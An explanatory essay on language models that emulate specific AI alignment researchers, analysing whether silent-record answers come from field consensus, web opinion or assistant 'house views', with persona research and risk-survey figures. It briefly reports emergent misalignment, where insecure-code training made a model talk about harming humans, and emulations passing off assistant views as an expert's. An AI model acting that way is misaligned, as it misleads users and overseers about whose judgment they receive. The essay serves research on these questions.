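# What an emulated researcher falls back on when the personal record is silent

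## What an emulated researcher is, and when the record is silent

An emulated researcher is a language model that answers questions as one particular researcher. Its builders give the model that person's papers, blog posts and recorded opinions, then ask what the person would think of a draft, a research plan or a proposed law. AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend, is one field where enthusiasts have proposed this, hoping to get more out of a small number of experts.

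No researcher publishes a view on everything, but an emulation will usually answer questions on the missing topics anyway. The emulation's fallback is the source of those answers. It might be the consensus of the person's field, typical opinion on the internet, or the views a company trained into its AI assistant.

### How a model comes to answer as one person

Developers build a modern language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they run enormous amounts of text through the model, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next word. The result is a base model, which only continues text. If the text so far is the start of an angry forum post or a physics paper, the model continues in the same manner. Its predictions rely on patterns in how different sorts of people write and what they tend to believe, so it also picks up something about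 individual researchers, provided they have written enough.

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant with a steady character. Developers train it further on examples of good responses and reward it for producing more like them. According to one account, the persona selection model, post-training picks out one character from the many that a base model can already write. Some developers write down the character they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that the AI company Anthropic intends for its assistant, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to generate practice conversations and rank possible responses, and the company can train later models on both.

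Parts of the document are contested. Askell and colleagues describe Anthropic's strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. Many alignment researchers think that bet is a mistake. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude, for the current period, to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical judgment. A researcher might agree with all of this or none of it, but an emulation built on such an assistant starts from a model trained toward one set of positions.

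There are two common ways to turn the assistant into a particular person. The simpler way is a prompt, which is text that the builder places before the question. *DeepConnect* (2026) describes a tool for finding collaborators in other disciplines that also lets a user rehearse a conversation with a simulated researcher before contacting the real one. Its prompt contains the researcher's name, areas of work and the abstracts of all their publications. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes a more elaborate version that stores three kinds of material: dated passages from the author's papers, summaries of how the author's thinking changed between periods, and a map of the author's main concepts with a description of how they reason and write. When a question arrives, the system loads the map and the description, looks up the period that seems relevant, searches for passages from it, and combines everything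 into one prompt.

The other way is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the person's own writing and so changes the model itself. Simon Willison, in *14 items tagged “fine-tuning”*, quotes guidance that fine-tuning suits specialized tasks and styles but is less reliable for recalling facts, while putting material in the prompt is like letting the model take an exam with open notes. If that is right, a fine-tuned emulation may match the researcher's prose much better than their thinking. A fluent imitation of someone's prose is persuasive even when the opinions in it came from elsewhere.

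*DeepConnect* represents an emulated researcher as P(R | Q, C), the probability of a response R given a question Q and a context C that holds the person's material. The formula yields a response to any question, even when C contains nothing about Q. In that case, what the model learned in pretraining and post-training determines the answer. Searching the person's papers does not solve this problem, because a search that ranks passages always has a top result. If the researcher never discussed the question, the search fills the prompt with the nearest thing they did discuss.

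### The “MIRI as a Service” proposal

*Project “MIRI as a Service”*, a post that was on the discussion site LessWrong by March 2023, lays out a concrete plan for emulating alignment researchers. It is named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit and one of the oldest organizations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The post starts with the idea of uploading alignment researchers' minds and running thousands of sped-up copies. Since nobody can do that, it proposes an approximation in which someone collects everything a person ever wrote, fine-tunes the best available language model on it, and repeats this whenever a better model comes out. The result would be a "mini-MIRI in your pocket" that could look for holes in a plan to confine an AI, criticize a research agenda, or explain how a newcomer's clever solution might go terribly wrong.

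If the exercise is repeated with each new model, as instructed, the fallback can change even though the researcher's writings stay the same. Two replicas of one researcher, made a year apart, could disagree about something the researcher never mentioned.

The proposal also does not clearly distinguish a person from a group. For a prototype, it suggests a dataset of all relevant writing, from Yudkowsky's tweets to the top alignment papers. A model trained on that mixture may learn what alignment researchers have in common better than what sets one apart. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, which builds a test from the papers of 217 AI researchers. In one experiment, they trained a single model (Qwen-3-8B) on many researchers at once, with a short profile indicating which one to imitate.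 Its word choice moved closer to the real papers, but its reasoning kept less to the author's usual way of framing problems, scoring 2.71 on a five-point scale, down from 3.51 when the model simply had the author's earlier work in its prompt. Training a separate model for each researcher scored 3.50, about the same as prompting.

The post's author had already tried a simpler starting point, a prompt telling a chatbot to imagine that it is the world's top alignment expert. The prompt then assigns this expert the opinions that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are right about the risk from misaligned AI, and that the first AI able to improve itself will probably arrive before 2030. It describes a school of thought and no particular person.

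One commenter proposed asking the emulation and the researcher the same questions, comparing their answers, and having the researcher rate how good a substitute the model is. This ought to be standard practice. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes a similar test, in which a team fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and had the model answer each of them four times. Experts on Dennett's work picked his answer out of the five 51% of the time, where guessing would have given 20%. That is an impressive result for a model that is now very old, but it measures whether an answer could pass for Dennett's, which is easier than giving the answer he would have given. He had also been publishing for half a century, so there can't have been many big questions in his field that his record didn't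 cover.

### What counts as a silent question

Suppose a researcher has written a lot about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and nothing about compute caps, which are legal limits on the computation a developer may use to train a model. Someone asks her emulation whether governments should impose a cap. This is a silent question because her personal record does not distinguish her answer from those of similar people.

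Suppose a well-informed guesser who knows only a researcher's field and career stage would estimate a 60% chance that she favors a compute cap. The guesser then reads everything she has published. If the estimate stays at about 60%, the record is silent. In symbols, P(answer | record) is roughly equal to P(answer | people like her). If the estimate moves to 90% or 20%, the record carries information about her in particular, even if she never used the words "compute cap".

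Silence, defined this way, comes in degrees, since a record can shift the odds a little. It also depends on whom one counts as similar, because a view that is ordinary among alignment researchers may be distinctive among computer scientists at large. The record can be silent even on a topic the researcher mentions, if she wrote only what everyone in her field writes. A silent record doesn't mean that she has no opinion, since she may have argued about compute caps with colleagues for years without any of it entering the record.

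The record can help answer a question it never mentions. Suppose the researcher has written nothing about compute caps, but once objected to a different AI rule on the ground that governments should never regulate by a number that companies can game. That principle applies to compute caps too, so an emulation can reasonably infer that she would probably oppose them. This answer is based on her own views, so it isn't a fallback. The inference is still shaky, because she might think computation is hard to fake, or make an exception to her principle because she thinks the danger outweighs her objection. A fair check is whether a careful reader could work out the same answer from her writings without knowing what her colleagues think.

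Gu and colleagues' results suggest that models are poor at this sort of inference. For each researcher, they withheld the papers on the most recent topic, gave the model only work on earlier topics, and asked it to reason through the newer research problems as that person would. This is close to a question on which the record is silent, though it concerns how someone approaches a problem, not what they believe about an issue. A second language model scored how well the output matched the real papers, from 1 to 5. GPT-5.1 scored highest with no history (3.64), slightly lower with the researcher's own earlier work (3.62), and lowest with a random other researcher's work (3.49). The other three models in the main comparison showed the same order. The gaps are small and automated scoring is imprecise, so these differences are weak evidence.

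Three senior PhD students also read a sample of the outputs. When GPT-5.1 was given the researcher's own earlier work, they judged 51% of the outputs to be simple imitation of past research, 38% to be failed attempts at the person's way of thinking, and 2% to be successes, though their agreement was only moderate. The large share of imitation suggests that when the record is silent on a question, a model may apply it anyway, for instance by proposing the researcher's favorite old method for a problem it doesn't fit. Such an answer looks personal but is wrong in a way that a fallback answer would not be.

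A record can also be out of date. On his website, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose opinions he does not share. A builder who follows the LessWrong recipe and collects everything he ever wrote will include those early essays. The notice would also be in the training data, but fine-tuning has no built-in step that applies it to the other texts. Dennett presented a milder form of the same problem. When the team asked him about robots with beliefs, his answer conflicted with his early work.

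Organizations also change direction. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* explains that donations used to pay for publications on alignment research and more recently paid for a technical governance team and a book. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the turn toward policy but wondered whether staff hired for their technical skills could make the change. A mini-MIRI from early 2023 would have had the least to draw on in the subjects MIRI then moved into.

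An outdated record does more harm than a silent one in at least one respect, because it gives the emulation real quotations to support a wrong answer. Dating the material helps, and *MirrorMind* attempts this by summarizing each period. But once a builder sets aside the statements a researcher has disowned, there may be nothing newer to replace them, which leaves the record silent on that question.

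### Three fallbacks, one question

In this example, the interpretability researcher's record really is silent, and her emulation is asked whether governments should cap the computation that goes into any one training run until alignment research has caught up. The answers below are invented to show how much the fallbacks can differ.

If the emulation falls back on field consensus, it gives the typical answer among people in her field. This might be a cautious yes, on the grounds that computation is one of the few things regulators can measure, with a warning that a fixed limit becomes outdated as training methods improve. A faithful version would also reflect that a sizable minority disagrees. It is somewhat unclear which field is hers, since interpretability, alignment and general machine learning researchers could each lean a different way. And a model learns about a field mostly from what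 its members publish, so it reproduces the opinions they write down, which can differ from what they believe.

General internet opinion is the mix of views in the web text the model saw in pretraining. An emulation that falls back on it might answer with a flat no, arguing that nobody could enforce a cap, that countries that ignored it would pull ahead, and that big companies would love a rule that kept small ones out. Internet opinion differs from public opinion because people who post a lot are not a fair sample of the public.

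The remaining possibility is that the emulation gives house views, the positions a post-trained assistant states when it isn't imitating anyone. It might explain that a cap could give safety work more time but could also concentrate power, that thoughtful people disagree, and that human oversight matters whatever governments decide. The answer is presented as the researcher's and may use her turns of phrase, but it is the assistant that has declined to take a side. An emulation made directly from a base model has no house views, since those come only from post-training.

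Actual answers can mix these sources, and on many questions the sources all agree, so it makes little practical difference which one the answer came from. When they disagree, it matters a great deal, because the reader believes they are getting one expert's judgment. If they are getting the field's consensus instead, the answer may still be a sensible guess, but it adds no independent opinion, so ten emulated researchers who all fall back on the same consensus amount to one source. If they are getting general internet opinion, they are mistaking the views of people who may never have studied the subject for an expert's. House views are especially awkward in alignment, where the company that trained the assistant has a stake in many of the questions. Readers can't count on noticing the substitution. When the team behind the Dennett model asked about free will, the experts preferred a stock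 statement of compatibilism, the view that free will is possible even in a deterministic world, to the answer Dennett had written. The team warned that readers may take a model's output for the author's own views, and in that case even people who knew his work well did so.

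## How a model chooses whose answer to give

When a language model continues a piece of text, it has to predict the next words without knowing for certain who is speaking. Researchers often describe this as a mixture. The model behaves as if it works out what each possible speaker would say, weights each of these by how likely that speaker is, and adds them together:

P(answer) = Σ w_k · P_k(answer)

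Here, k is a speaker, P_k(answer) is the probability that this speaker would give the answer, and w_k is the weight on that speaker, with all the weights adding up to 1. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024), a method for bringing out a chosen personality in a model, uses a version of this formula that covers every persona the model can express. For an emulated researcher, four speakers are enough: the person, the person's field, the web at large and the assistant. The formula only describes how the model behaves, and nobody has found a literal list of speakers stored inside one.

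### What the record does on a silent question

When the researcher's record doesn't cover a question, the model's estimate of her answer is the same as its estimate for people like her. Her own term therefore adds no information, and its weight can be counted toward theirs. The answer then depends on the other weights. Her papers still matter because their style and vocabulary change those weights.

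Some invented numbers illustrate the earlier example of the interpretability researcher and the compute cap. A member of her field would say yes to a cap with probability 0.8, a typical web writer with probability 0.3, and the assistant, which mostly declines to take a side, with probability 0.1. At first, the prompt contains only the question and a name the model barely recognizes, so the model gives a weight of 0.2 to the field, 0.1 to the web and 0.7 to the assistant. The probability of a yes is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.26.

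Now the builder adds her papers. They never mention compute caps, but they are full of phrases alignment researchers use, and a member of the field is six times as likely to write text like this as either of the other two speakers. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, multiplies the field's weight by six, which gives 1.2, and then divides all three weights by their new total of 2.0. The field's weight becomes 0.6, and the other two become 0.05 and 0.35. The chance that the emulation supports a cap rises from about a quarter to 0.53, even though the papers give no information about her opinion of caps.

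This assumes that the model can predict the field's opinion accurately. If it was trained on little of the field's writing, it might put the field's probability of yes at 0.4, closer to web opinion, and with the same weights the answer falls to 0.29. It will probably also be worse at recognizing the field's style. If her papers look only twice as likely to come from the field, the field's weight is only 0.33 and the answer drops to 0.22. So coverage affects both the field's weight and the opinion the model attributes to it. Researchers can test this by removing a subject from the pretraining data and seeing how the answers change.

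| Invented case | Weight on field | Weight on web | Weight on assistant | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and name only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Her papers added | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Papers added, field's view poorly known | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Papers added, field's view and style poorly known | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

### Do real models update like this?

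Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. They put up to 128 examples of a character agreeing or disagreeing with statements in its prompt, then checked whether the model answered new statements as that character would. The characters included a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning. With a few examples, the model mostly gave its usual answers. As the number of examples grew, the share of answers matching the character rose over a fairly short range and then leveled off, forming an S-shaped curve.

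Bayes' rule predicts a curve like this. The log odds of one speaker over another equal the starting log odds plus the evidence in the prompt. In the compute cap example, the odds of the field over the assistant start at 2 to 7 and end at 12 to 7. Bigelow and colleagues found that doubling the number of examples less than doubled the evidence. They could also shift the starting odds by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Their formula predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that a prompt and a starting weight trade off roughly as the mixture account says, although an S-shaped curve with adjustable parameters can fit a lot of data.

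If emulated researchers follow the same curve, its steep part is a problem. Two builders could choose slightly different sets of passages from the same papers, neither mentioning compute caps, and end up with emulations that disagree about compute caps.

Another team looked inside the network for the weight it gives each persona. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), a post-trained model processed a growing list of statements by one of three personas. The team described the model's internal state as a blend of three directions, one for each persona, and by the end the correct persona's share averaged 0.96. They couldn't check whether the model updated by the ideal amount, because nobody knows what starting weights a pretrained model has.

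How distinctive the text is matters more than how much of it there is. Choi and Li gave a small Llama-2 chat model three statements by a target persona and asked whether it would agree with other statements. They chose the three by a likelihood ratio, preferring statements to which a version of the model fine-tuned on the persona assigned much higher probability than the original model did. The model then matched the persona 88.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for three random statements and 65.5% for none. When told to assume it had the named trait, with no examples, it matched 53.9% of the time, less often than when the persona wasn't mentioned. These results come from one old model answering yes-or-no questions, but they suggest that "answer as this researcher" may accomplish less than builders hope.

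A model can also use the wording of a question to choose whose answer to give. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), researchers used a model's activations to predict, before it began answering, whether its answer would be truthful. The predictions improved as the model processed more of the question, and were no better than guessing when based on the instruction alone. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up on the question's style or on false assumptions in it. The same question about compute caps might therefore get one answer in the language of an alignment forum and another in the language of a newspaper.

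Even the chat format favors the assistant as the speaker. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that seems to represent the assistant's persona and is strongest on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Most emulations reply after that same marker, so each reply starts with some evidence that the assistant is speaking.

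### Post-training as a change of weights

The persona selection model fits the mixture formula easily, because in it the assistant is one speaker among many and post-training raises its weight. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an Anthropic blog post, sets out the account and the evidence for it.

In its strictest form, the account treats each training example as evidence. If training rewards a reply to a message, the model puts more weight on the kinds of characters who would reply that way. Marks and colleagues use this to explain some odd experimental results. Training a model to write insecure code, with no mention of violence, made it talk about harming humans. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Training on insecure code did not have this broad effect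 when the user's message explicitly asked for such code, presumably because anyone might write bad code on request.

On this account, fine-tuning a model on a researcher's papers from 2015 may also give it evidence that the speaker lives in 2015. If each training example begins with an instruction to write as the researcher, the model may learn that the assistant is good at imitating her, whereas without the instruction it may learn that the assistant is someone like her. These are inferences, and nobody seems to have tested them on emulated researchers.

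In the comments on the LessWrong post *The persona selection model*, one critic argued that the account could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the critic said, so if the training had caused no broader harm, supporters of the account could have counted that as a success. The reply was that the code in the experiment looked deliberately sabotaged, and that nobody could have explained the opposite result for the bird names. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away but still wanted predictions made in advance. That seems reasonable, since nearly all of the evidence came before the post.

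*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could read emotional content from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of post-trained models, which suggests that post-training reuses much of what pretraining built. But Marks and colleagues cite research that found a small share of features, under 1% in one case, only in the post-trained model.

### Is the assistant the whole story?

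Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behavior the character explains, and they lay out a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, the model is an alien creature, which AI researchers often call a shoggoth, that wears the assistant as a mask and could in principle take it off. In between, post-training builds a simple mechanism for switching between characters, and this mechanism can serve a purpose that none of the characters has. The blog post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes the list as closer to free association than a thorough set of hypotheses.

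The dispute matters for an emulation because it bears on whether a prompt can really replace the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads would mean solving an easy probability problem, and tails would mean helping to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this setup, the model consistently favored the outcome the assistant would prefer, while the base model it was built from usually stayed near 50%.

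The model was completing the user's words, so the assistant's preferences had affected someone else's speech. One possible explanation, which Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage", is that post-training strengthens the assistant's traits in every character the model simulates. If that is right, the mixture formula needs a correction, because post-training would change both the weight on the field member and the model's prediction of what a field member would say. An emulation with almost no weight left on the assistant could then still lean toward house views.

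The influence isn't present in every case. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a code file and continued the file, as a base model might. It is hard to say which of these cases an emulated researcher resembles more, since the emulation speaks as someone else but usually inside a chat.

The balance may also shift as companies do more reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good results. A LessWrong commenter argued that enough of this would gradually distort the assistant until it resembled no one in the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues consider this possible, but had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when the amount of such training grew a lot.

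### When the assistant plays the researcher

The second account keeps the assistant in place throughout. The builder asks for a researcher, the assistant agrees to play her, and everything she appears to believe is the assistant's idea of what she believes:

P(answer) = P_assistant(answer | asked to play the researcher)

Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case one level down, where a hidden character plays the assistant. They distinguish a faithful actor, who keeps personal views out of the part, from an unfaithful one, such as an actor who uses the role of Hamlet to campaign for higher pay for actors. A faithful assistant playing the researcher would be hard to distinguish from a change of weights. An unfaithful one might soften the field's view every time, whoever it was playing.

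The best evidence that something like this happens comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. For each role, the models answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts. The researchers discarded answers in which the model didn't take on the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get the role's position in the model's activation space. They found the default assistant's position in the same way.

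They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. On a scale where the most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the professional end. On the next nine directions, it was somewhere in the middle. The Assistant Axis is the assistant's average position minus the roles' average position, and it points in much the same direction as the main one.

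Pretraining seems to have produced this arrangement. The main directions in Gemma's base model were nearly identical to those in the post-trained version. Steering base models toward the assistant's end made them describe their purpose more often in terms a therapist or consultant would use, and less often in religious terms. Both results fit the idea that post-training moves a model toward characters it already had.

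The researcher role is also near the assistant's end. Lu and colleagues gave models 50 roles from that end, including researcher, debugger and lawyer, and asked them questions such as what their names were. Without steering, the models usually did the job while still presenting themselves as AI systems. Qwen, told to be an economist and asked where it came from, answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the team steered it away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

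So a prompt that asks for a researcher may not take the model very far from the assistant. In the mixture account, careful academic prose is only weak evidence that the writer isn't the assistant, because the assistant writes that way too. A persona with a very different style, such as a pirate, would be much easier to elicit convincingly. Still, Lu and colleagues tested generic jobs rather than named people, and they scored whether the model claimed to be an AI. A model could identify itself as Qwen and then accurately describe what an economist thinks.

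Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a single set of preferences behind the roles. They trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from the model's activations, to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B would choose when it answered as the assistant. They applied the same probe to the model playing other personas. The evil persona's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. The personas seem to share some of the mechanism that produces preferences, even though their preferences differ.

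If one agent were behind every role, its own preferences ought to show through, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this. That counts against the strongest version of the actor account, but a faithful actor would leave no such trace, and choosing between tasks is very different from having a view on compute caps. The probes also worked less well across personas than within one. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe trained on the assistant gave essentially no information about a version of the model fine-tuned to be a sadist, and the reverse was also true. Fine-tuning may separate a character from the assistant more thoroughly than a prompt does, but this evidence comes from only one fine-tuned character.

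### Or post-training just narrows the answers

A more mundane explanation is that post-training mostly makes a model's answers less varied. It penalizes mistakes, and many mistakes are unusual, so the model learns to avoid unusual outputs in general. Developers also tend to run models at settings that favor the most likely words. An emulation might therefore sound like the assistant simply because it always gives the safe, typical answer.

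In the compute cap example, 80% of the field says yes, which is odds of 4 to 1. If narrowing cubes the odds, they become 64 to 1, and the emulation says yes more than 98% of the time. One in five members of the field disagrees with the cap, but an emulation of one of them would almost never say so. The near-uniform answers would look like a firm consensus or a steady character, but they would only reflect the loss of the minority view through narrowing.

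Narrowing on its own cannot reverse a majority on a yes-or-no question. If a base model given the researcher's papers usually says yes, and its post-trained version usually declines to answer or says no, something besides narrowing is involved. Comparing matched base and post-trained models is therefore a good first check. The check is less reliable with free text, because always choosing the most likely next word doesn't necessarily produce the most likely overall opinion.

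More text would help distinguish a change of weights from an unfaithful actor. In the invented example, if her papers are sixty times more likely to come from the field, instead of six times, the chance of a yes rises to 0.76, close to the field's 0.8. An actor who always lets a quarter of the assistant's view through would stay at about 0.63 no matter how many papers the builder added.

Asking the same question many times would also help. A mixture should produce whole answers from different speakers, such as the field's yes on one run and the assistant's polite refusal to choose on another. Each answer should be fairly consistent internally, because its opening words become evidence for what follows. An unfaithful actor would produce the same hedged yes nearly every time. But narrowing would also make the runs alike, so the test works best on a model that still gives varied answers.

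Steering could distinguish narrowing from the other two accounts. If the assistant was affecting an emulation's opinions, moving the emulation away from the assistant's end of the axis should bring them closer to the field's, but there is no particular reason to expect this if the answers had merely become less varied. Lu and colleagues measured how steering changed a model's identity and the harm in its answers, so someone would still have to test its effect on opinions.

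## How to tell the three fallbacks apart

Steering a model, or comparing it with its base version, requires access that companies often don't give to outsiders. A simpler test only requires putting the same questions to the emulation, to people in the researcher's field, to the public, and to the same model when it isn't imitating anyone, then checking whose answers are most like the emulation's. Nobody seems to have run the full test on an emulated researcher, but several teams have tried parts of it on simulated members of the public.

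### A test procedure

The tester should ask questions on which the possible sources disagree. The compute cap question from the invented example would work well, since the field, the web and the assistant each lean a different way on it. The tester should also ask a few questions that the record does settle, to check that the emulation uses its material at all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers from advanced AI, lists Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as above 95%, so an emulation of him that says 10% fails this check.

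Next, the tester hides the researcher's known answers to the test questions by deleting every passage that contains them from the prompt, the searchable archive and any fine-tuning data. The tester can't delete them from a finished model's pretraining data, so the model may have memorized an answer the researcher gave in a popular blog post. Asking her new questions in private is safer, since no model can have seen those answers.

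The tester then runs three versions of the same model, with identical wording and settings. The full emulation gets all of the person's material. The field-only persona gets only her field and career stage ("an alignment researcher ten years into her career"). The empty persona gets only the question, so a post-trained model answers with its house views. Answers vary from run to run, so each version should answer every question several times.

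The field-only persona shows the model's estimate of what the field believes. That estimate may be wrong, so the tester also needs a survey of the field. Internet opinion is the hardest source to measure. The best guide is probably a base model's answer to a neutrally worded question. If no base model is available, a public poll is a rough substitute.

For questions about probabilities, log-odds are a sensible way to measure how far apart two answers are:

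logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

distance = |logit(emulation's answer) − logit(reference answer)|

On the log-odds scale, 1% and 2% are 0.70 apart, while 50% and 51% are only 0.04 apart. This suits unlikely events, where doubling a small probability is a substantial disagreement. For a yes-or-no question, the tester can use the share of runs in which the model said yes as its probability, with a small adjustment when every run agrees, because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite. The typical distance over many questions then suggests a source for the model's answers.

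| What the full emulation's answers resemble | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The empty persona, and not the field survey | House views |
| The field-only persona and the field survey | Field consensus |
| The field-only persona, but not the field survey | A mistaken idea of what the field believes |
| The base model or a public poll, and none of the others | General internet opinion |
| Her private answers, including where she differs from her colleagues | Her own record |

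Finally, the researcher answers the same questions again a few weeks later without looking at her earlier answers. If her estimates typically shift by 0.5 in log-odds, an emulation that misses them by 0.5 is doing about as well as she does. A tester doesn't need her answers to see which source the emulation resembles. But an emulation that agrees with most of her field might have reasoned correctly from her writings, because she holds that view too. Only her answers to other questions can show whether it follows her when she disagrees with the field.

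### A worked question: the chance of catastrophe

Alignment researchers often argue about the probability that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and there are unusually good data on what others say about it. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each model also gave a range, a likely cause and a short explanation. The models had no web access and no system prompt (the standing instructions that usually come before a conversation), so they were in effect empty personas.

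The models' median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically are from the mean, was 4.6 percentage points, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause was losing control of AI. The models' answers seem to be converging, since the standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones.

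Kauk took the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey reached 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 1,321 of them answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The standard deviation was 23 points, five times the models', and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

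Most of those researchers don't work on alignment, so they are a questionable reference for someone who does. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organizations including MIRI, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The 44 who replied gave a median 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research, and a median 30% chance of the same outcome because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Most people didn't reply, and their views are unknown, so these medians are only a rough guide to the field in 2021.

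Public opinion is harder to compare. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, reports an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The poll shows how many people are worried, but not what probability they would give. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports probabilities from an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the 2023 question. Their mean before the event was 50.5%, but people who go to an event about AI catastrophe are a poor sample of the public.

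### Why an answer of 11% doesn't settle it

Suppose an emulated alignment researcher answers 11% to a question their record doesn't cover. In log-odds, that answer is 0.1 from the models' 10% (−2.09 against −2.20), 0.7 from the 20% in Bensinger's question about safety research, and 0.9 from the AI researchers' 5%. At first glance, the emulation has fallen back on house views.

| Whose answer | Figure | Distance from 11% |
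|---|---|---|
| Language models in 2026, median | 10% | 0.1 |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | 0.9 |
| AI researchers in 2023, mean | 16.2% | 0.4 |
| AI researchers in December 2024, median | 10% | 0.1 |
| People working on AI risk in 2021, too little safety research, median | 20% | 0.7 |
| People working on AI risk in 2021, AI not doing what was intended, median | 30% | 1.2 |
| Audience at a Harvard event, mean | 50.5% | 2.1 |

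The fourth row undermines that conclusion. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, asked the same question again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that the median had doubled to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. AI researchers now give the same typical answer as the models, so an emulation at 11% is equally close to both. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the organizers think the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, but it is still a better reference than the 2023 survey.

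The agreement may not be a coincidence. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training. Most of the models can't have learned their answer from the newer survey, since about half came out before March 2026. But published estimates around 10% were already common by then. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and 10% for Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. If the assistants learned their answer from sources like these, their house view on this question is largely a copy of published opinion.

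The reference for house views should also come from the model behind the emulation, not from 241 models combined. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical model's estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. If the emulation's own model gives 7% as an empty persona, then 11% is 0.5 away from its house view in log-odds. Measuring that house view takes more than one run, because real differences between models and settings explained only 54% of the variation in single answers, but 85% after averaging five runs.

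An answer of 11% is also not unusual for a human expert. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents to the newer survey answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. Measuring only the distance from the median misses this spread. An answer of 11% could come from the assistant, from a decent guess about a typical AI researcher, or from something in her papers pointing to it.

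The surveys also covered different outcomes. The AI Impacts question is about extinction or permanent disempowerment, while Bensinger's questions are about a future drastically less valuable than it could have been, which might include a happy future that wastes most of its potential. One of Bensinger's respondents complained about this ambiguity and tried to "split the difference". Another gave 50% for the second question, but said the most plausible narrow reading would make it about 15%. That is a change of 1.7 in log-odds, more than the distance from 11% to any of the researchers' medians in the table.

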